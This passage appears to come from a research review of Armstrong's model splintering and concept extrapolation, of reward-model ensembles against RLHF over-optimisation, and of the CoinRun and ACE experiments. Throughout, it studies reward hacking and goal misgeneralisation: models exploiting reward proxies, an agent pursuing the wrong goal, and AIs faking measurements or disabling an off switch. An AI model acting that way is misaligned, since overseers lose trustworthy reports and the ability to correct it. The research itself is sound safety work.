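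Steiner uses these standards to judge existing proposals and does not claim to have solved the problem. For example, limiting an AI's side effects helps keep the world familiar but does little to stop the AI from doing bad things in familiar situations. It is also a major drawback if people want the AI to make large changes.

When a commenter asked how Steiner's sequence compared with Armstrong's work, Steiner said the biggest contrast was that, as far as he could remember, he had written the whole sequence without the word "utility". He was also less interested in using existing tools to build imperfect models of people than in new technology that could learn the full structure of such models. The commenter thought Armstrong wanted to end up with a utility function because an agent that maximises one, unlike other systems, is stable when it reflects on itself.

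The commenter also objected that sometimes every option is out of distribution, because the future differs from the past, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies. An AI that followed Steiner's advice would therefore have to distinguish new situations where the models of people still agree from those where they don't. Disagreement is a useful warning only if the models disagree where they are wrong.

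### Ensembles of learned reward models

Language models offer a partial test of this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy, and if the training goes too far, the result is what researchers call over-optimisation, where the scores keep rising while the quality of the answers falls.

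An ensemble replaces the single reward model with several. Averaging their scores is equivalent to using an equally weighted mixture of goals, and taking the lowest score is the worst-case rule. Neither method fully tests Armstrong's thesis, because a handful of networks fitted to the same comparisons may not include an ideal goal. The experiments mostly show how hard it is to include one just by training more models.

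Early results were encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A much larger reward model replaced human judges, and the researchers reversed a quarter of its preferences to imitate human disagreement. They then used the ensemble to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. Averaging the five scores still led to over-optimisation, but taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the models from the average, practically eliminated it. In reinforcement learning, these two rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model.

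Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found clearer limits using human preferences. They pretrained five models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models per task. When the task was summarizing Reddit posts, the summary picked by a single reward model beat one from the original language model 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% with five reward models that shared their pretraining and 90% with five pretrained separately.

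Yet all the members of an ensemble could reward the same flaw. In the human comparisons for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were in list format. After the assistant was trained against the ensemble, about 50% of its answers were. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and summaries from a model trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training leads the language model to produce text very different from the comparisons, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

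More recent tests have had mixed results. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) compared a single reward model with an ensemble of three that included a penalty for disagreement. The figures below show how often a larger model preferred the trained model's answer to one written by a person.

| Task and language model | Before reinforcement learning | One reward model | Three with a penalty |
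|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

The ensemble did worse on every summarisation test. It did better at following instructions, but only because the single reward model made the language model worse, while the ensemble left it about as good as it had been at the start. The comparison puts the ensemble at somewhat of a disadvantage, because Ono and colleagues used smaller members to keep the total size equal. But larger members did not help the smallest Pythia model. Four of the six ensemble results also come from a single training run.

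### Errors that all the members share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show mathematically why more members may add little. If J evaluators each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the error in their average score is

σ² × [1/J + (1 − 1/J)ρ].

Adding evaluators shrinks the first term towards zero, but the whole expression never falls below ρσ². In one test, four evaluators were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of evaluators would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

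Scores alone are not enough to detect an error that all the evaluators share. If every evaluator overrates long answers by the same amount, their scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were that much better. Detecting the error requires evidence from outside the ensemble, or further assumptions about how the errors arise.

Afrin and Shihab also had five evaluators choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. At least one of the answers was correct for about 37% of the problems. Choosing by average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single evaluators achieved on average. Several other rules, including using each answer's lowest score and penalising disagreement, did not reliably beat the plain average. The language model that wrote the answers was small and seldom right, so the test could easily have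 missed modest differences.

The choice between a mixture and a worst-case rule may matter less than Armstrong's comparison suggests. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both from a single formula. If r is the uncertain score of an answer, the AI maximises

−β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the possible scores and β sets the degree of caution. When β is very large, this is the ordinary average. As β approaches zero, it becomes the lowest score, and in between it is roughly the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Hahami and colleagues stress that such a penalty helps only if the variance reflects what the reward models really don't know. If every member gives an answer the same wrong score, the formula returns that score for any β.

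Members that look more diverse still share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models, so variety reduced the shared errors but did not remove them.

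Fresh evidence about people's preferences seems to help more than extra models. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training. In each round, a simulated human made new comparisons of the latest language model's answers. Averaging the reward models from all the rounds gave no significant gain over using only the newest. Pooling all the comparisons to train one reward model worked best, although ensembles came close when their members were larger. The grid-world robot similarly improved by learning from people's reactions to its actions. A small amount of over-optimisation still remained after four rounds under every design Wolf and colleagues tried.

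## Model splintering, concept extrapolation and the CoinRun test

Training more reward models cannot supply a variable that all of them lack. Armstrong's work on model splintering is meant to address this problem. As an AI learns, it draws distinctions it couldn't draw before, which can make its goal ambiguous. He wants the AI to notice when this happens and then either extend the goal sensibly or ask for help.

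### Models, refinements and rewards

Armstrong writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features, or properties, that the model can describe. E is the set of environments in which the model applies. Q is a probability distribution that gives the likely values of some features when the AI knows others. In a model of an ideal gas, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas, E covers ordinary conditions, and Q encodes the ideal gas law.

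A new model M* refines M if it covers at least the same environments and is better by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. The van der Waals equation, for example, refines the ideal gas model by accounting for the space molecules take up, which differs between gases. A litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen are the same environment in the ideal gas model but different environments in the refined one. A map, q, links each such environment in the new model to its counterpart in the old one, here by ignoring molecular size.

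Suppose the AI has a reward function R, defined on the old model. A refactoring of R is a reward function R* on the new model that gives the same rewards wherever the old model applied:

R*(e) = R(q(e)).

This equation does not determine the reward in environments that the old model did not cover. The reward splinters if it has several natural refactorings that differ in those environments.

### Rubes and bleggs

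Armstrong's main example comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Rubes are smooth red cubes that stay dark at night. Bleggs are furry blue eggs that glow. People reward an AI for each rube it finds, and they identify rubes by colour alone, but the AI also records shape, texture and glow. It could be getting its reward for red objects, for cubes, for smooth objects or for dark ones. It could also be getting it for a mixture, such as

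cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red.

This formula gives a rube a score of 1 + ½ + ½ − 1 = 1 and a blegg a score of 0. Both scores are correct, even though the formula counts redness as a defect.

The extra features do no harm while every object is a rube or a blegg, because all these rules agree. Then the AI meets a red egg that is furry and glows. The reward splinters, because the egg is worth 1 to an AI that counts red objects, 0 to one that counts cubes and −1 under the mixed formula.

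Armstrong adds that the AI should always look for splintering relative to its training environment, not its latest model. Suppose it enters the wider world recording only colour and keeps counting red objects. When it later learns about shape, its latest model already counts red eggs as rewarded, so counting red objects looks like the only natural continuation. Only a comparison with the original training environment shows that counting cubes would have fitted the rewards there equally well.

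### Finding a variable that nobody listed

Under this scheme the designers don't have to list every important variable in advance. For example, the AI might discover that all the rubes in its training contained palladium and all the bleggs vanadium, which neither it nor its trainers had known. If many rubes elsewhere contain vanadium, the AI can tell that its reward is now ambiguous. Likewise, an AI whose goal mentions only GDP and human survival might come to understand happiness and find that it rose with GDP in its training examples. The AI might then treat it as an open question whether people want one without the other.

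Features that never varied in training are harder to protect. An AI that learns to tell happy people from sad ones sees only humans in training, so nothing in its rewards discourages it from replacing them all with cheerful robots. Armstrong suggested a penalty based on log Q(e), which becomes more negative the less probable an environment was under the training model. He thought this was almost certainly too restrictive, since the date is also a feature and the AI would lose reward for doing anything after its training ended. The designers can exempt features they are happy to see change, but then they need to know which features those are, which brings back part of the original problem. The penalty also can't protect a variable that the AI never models.

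The more the reward splinters, the more conservative the AI should become. Armstrong had complained that quantilizers and pessimistic agents have an adjustable level of caution but no good guide for setting it. The degree of splintering would provide one. The AI could also use it to decide when to ask people for feedback, which is too slow and expensive to request all the time.

Armstrong described this as almost the same as Inverse Reward Design, an earlier method that treats the reward function the designers wrote as evidence about the one they meant. An AI using that method considers every reward function that could have led to the observed rewards, assumes that the true one is among them, and follows the worst-case rule. Armstrong preferred to say that the reward is known but its features have become uncertain. This matters for features that were missing from the AI's model when it received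 its rewards, because no candidate reward function drawn up then could have included them. He granted that the process can be redescribed afterwards as Bayesian updating, but thought this beside the point because the difficulty lies in finding the missing feature and deciding what to do with it. This is a considerable shift from his earlier posts, which relied mostly on a well-built Bayesian mixture.

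### Extending a concept

Armstrong and Gorman later distinguished the breakdown, which they call model splintering, from concept extrapolation, which repairs it by carrying the concept over to the new model. When the concept is a goal or a value, they call these value splintering and value extrapolation.

Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, illustrate this with death. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because a stopped heart was accompanied by permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. A police AI using that definition today would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Doctors later switched to brain death, which kept most of the old meaning, but a technology for rebuilding brains would force another change. Franklin and colleagues argue that every concept outside mathematics is a bundle of correlated features, and that those correlations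 can fail. They count Goodhart's law among the resulting problems.

A concept may have more than one reasonable successor. In episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Armstrong gave the example of temperature, which now means both a quantity in physics and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. He doubted that any theory could show in advance that human values will extend safely, and considered this mostly a question for experiment. His favourite example of success was the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which the people who wrote the phrase did not intend.

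He also linked the idea to the AI safety researcher Nate Soares's warning that an AI's abilities may at some point generalise much more easily than its goals. In Armstrong's terms, the AI's model of the world improves while its goals are still defined in terms of the old model.

### What counts as natural

The definition of splintering depends on the word "natural". Without it, every reward would splinter all the time. An AI could count all red objects except one cube, and if that cube never appeared in training, the rule would fit the training rewards perfectly. Armstrong therefore requires a natural refactoring to be simple, in some sense, and to match the old reward approximately. He admits that the definition is full of "caveats and weaselly terms". The two central terms, simplicity and approximate agreement, still have no accepted measure.

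Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pressed this point with the example of the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps reaching new lengths. Filan argued that any value has a possible version that reverses when the blockchain grows by one more block. Armstrong agreed that models splinter constantly in this sense, but said that the AI could combine the possible extensions conservatively and that the odd ones would mostly cancel out. Filan replied that if one extension values human life at +1 and another values it at −1, the average is zero and the AI stops caring about human life.

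Armstrong answered that a sudden loss of value is no more likely than a sudden doubling, so the two average out to the original value. This works for 0 and 2, which average to 1, but a reversal to −1 would need an equally likely jump to +3, and Filan asked what would make the AI assign such probabilities. Armstrong compared this to the problem of induction, where only a prior rules out the sun failing to rise tomorrow. He would base the prior on simplicity, on the fact that human values in general don't reverse for no reason, and on people saying they don't want theirs to. This is sensible, but it means that much of what "natural" means has to come from human judgement. He also called conservative combination "more a placeholder than a full method", and said it fails for goals that are strictly opposed.

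A commenter on the 2020 post objected that going out of distribution is different from changing one's model. Suppose a classifier learns from photographs of black cats and white dogs, then receives a photograph of a white cat. The white cat is out of distribution, but the classifier's features and probabilities haven't changed. Armstrong asked why the difference mattered if the same remedies might work for both. The commenter replied that the two call for different kinds of prevention. Designers can keep unfamiliar inputs away from the classifier in one case, and restrict how the AI revises its own model in the other. Armstrong was more interested in what an AI can do once it suspects a problem, ideally without anyone switching it off.

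The same commenter warned that measures of uncertainty prevent many failures but will never detect every unknown danger before it does harm. Armstrong said he saw detection as a matter of degree, and as one part of a process for handling such situations automatically. He did not guarantee that every danger would be detected, so an AI that relies on splintering to decide when to be careful will sometimes act boldly when it should not.

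### The CoinRun experiment

In the AXRP interview, Armstrong said that people misunderstood his approach as a way of choosing between possible extensions of a goal. He thought the bigger challenge was to get the right extension among the candidates. He said that most of the problem is already solved if an AI is unsure whether to make videos of happy people or to make people happy.

Aligned AI's algorithm for producing such a list is called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested it on goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the far left and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. A level ends if the agent touches lava or a monster, or after 1,000 time-steps. In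 training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere.

The researchers trained a standard agent for 200 million time-steps on 100,000 levels. In the test levels, it ran past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall. It still collected many coins on the way, so they compared it with a baseline that moves right and jumps at random.

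The ACE agent began with the same kind of training. It then explored 50 test levels without reward, moving mainly right and recording the first 50 time-steps of each. ACE compared these recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two hypotheses about the reward, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two. Another version showed a person one high-scoring image for each hypothesis and asked which was correct. It then trained for another 100,000 time-steps on test levels, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward. Armstrong and colleagues measured how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 test levels.

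| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (moves right) | 55.50% | – |
| Standard | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent (average of both hypotheses) | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| One human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The paper describes the last result as more than four times better than the standard agent, but that compares how far each agent's success rate exceeds the baseline. The success rates themselves are 59% for the standard agent and 72% for the better one. With 50,000 levels, the random choice of levels typically shifts a success rate by only about 0.2 percentage points either way. The paper gives one figure per agent, so it does not show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

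The prudent agent is the direct test of Armstrong's thesis because it acts on a Bayesian mixture of goals without being told which one is right. It achieved half the improvement that came from having a human choose the goal. This is evidence that averaging over goals can improve performance on a goal that a standard agent ignores.

The conditions were favourable, though. The goals of going right and getting the coin conflict far less than the left and right squares in Armstrong's robot example, since even the baseline picks up most coins by moving right. The correct goal was also one of only two, so it had half the weight in the average. Demski argues that a mixture may sacrifice the true goal completely when its weight is below half. With ten hypotheses of equal weight, nine of them wrong, the prudent agent might have done much worse. Armstrong had also told Filan, about a similar task with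 images, that settling on exactly two possibilities is a human judgement about which features matter.

Extra practice may also explain part of the gain. The version with the human choice trained on test levels, whereas the standard agent never saw one before its test. Practice alone is an unlikely explanation, because the additional training was only 0.05% as long as the original and the agent turned back for coins that the standard agent ignored. Testing a standard agent with the same extra training but the wrong goal would have shown whether practice contributed. The paper does not give the length of any extra training for the prudent agent.

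### How ACE makes its hypotheses disagree

The CoinRun paper called ACE proprietary and did not explain how it worked. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) published a version for classifiers in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Aligned AI partly funded the work, and a patent is pending. The method trains several classifiers to all give the right answers on the labelled examples. It then finds the unlabelled examples on which they already disagree most, and trains them to disagree more confidently on those. The models in an ordinary ensemble of reward models tend to share errors because they are not trained to disagree.

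The user has to tell ACE the minimum share of new examples on which the concepts differ. Daniels and colleagues tested it on six sets of images and text in which two concepts always went together in training, and varied how often the concepts differed in the new examples. A version set to at least 10% beat two rival methods when the true share was 10%, but became less accurate as the share rose. A version set to 50% was the best at 50% and above, but did poorly below that. After training, the researchers used the correct test answers to work out which classifier had learnt which concept. The scores therefore show whether the right concept was among the candidates, but not how an AI would identify it.

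Another of their tests is closer to Goodhart's law. An AI may tamper with the measurements people use to judge its work, and the task is to distinguish real successes from faked ones. A specialised method that looks for evidence of tampering did best on both datasets. ACE came within one percentage point of it on one dataset and beat the simpler methods on the other, without using any measurements that might have been faked.

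Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers can also meet the training objective by disagreeing about something irrelevant, so the intended concept may again be missing. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, which studies this family of methods, found that the best learning algorithm depends on the unlabelled data, and that using the second-best can lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Adding more hypotheses did not solve this in practice. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to cope with surprises, because an AI in a new situation can't choose its unlabelled data to suit its algorithm.

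### Value generalisation

Armstrong now calls the whole problem value generalisation. The first part of his *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026) treats Goodhart's law as one case of it, in which a proxy works in the environment where people defined it but fails in the new environment where an AI optimises it. He argues that researchers cannot avoid the problem by solving something simpler first, because safeguards also depend on concepts that can splinter. For example, an AI that is indifferent to its off switch won't stop anyone from pressing it, but might melt the switch down for the metal.

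In the second part, from August 2026, Armstrong proposes a research programme or company to work on three AI abilities: recognising when a situation is new in a way that affects people's values, working out which features should determine the decision, and then reaching a good decision and criticising it. He expects success to make AI more capable as well as safer, and gives this as a reason to start while systems are weaker.

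He also claims, in *Value generalisation 2* (2026), that current language models lack the strong generalisation that people have. To illustrate this, he described someone gripping a "fellow" by the neck and arguing that he was too small, pale and stupid to be human. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 concluded that the fellow was human. It recognised the story in which Diogenes mocks Plato's definition of man by holding up a plucked chicken, but did not suggest that the fellow might be a chicken. One deliberately misleading prompt is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and Armstrong acknowledges that these models succeed on almost any benchmark. A commenter on the programme argued that models trained on human writing should extend values about as widely as people do. Armstrong says his plan does not depend on his claim about current models, and that the work becomes more urgent if that claim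 is wrong.

One reader of the CoinRun results doubted that capable AIs need special help. The reader argued that an AI able to do science would notice that the coin had moved, see that two goals fitted its training, and run an experiment or ask someone, while an AI that couldn't do this would be too limited to be very dangerous. Armstrong's later argument suggests that an AI could know what people would want without adopting that as its goal. The standard CoinRun agent shows the risk on a small scale, since playing better would only have taken it to the right-hand wall faster.

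Better tests will be hard to design. ACE once had to separate tanks from forests when all the photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days, and it distinguished the tanks from the darkness. Armstrong points out that a model trained on enough pictures of tanks could now pass the same test without extending any concept, because the examples would not be new to it.

In the comments on *Value generalisation 2*, Armstrong argued that people can describe failures such as Goodhart's law and can therefore require the AI to avoid them. He has suggested one warning sign, a candidate goal that suddenly becomes very easy to satisfy. This would catch an AI that discovers how to fake its measurements, but it would also flag a cheap new cure for a disease. To tell the two apart, the AI would still need a good idea of what people wanted from the measurements.
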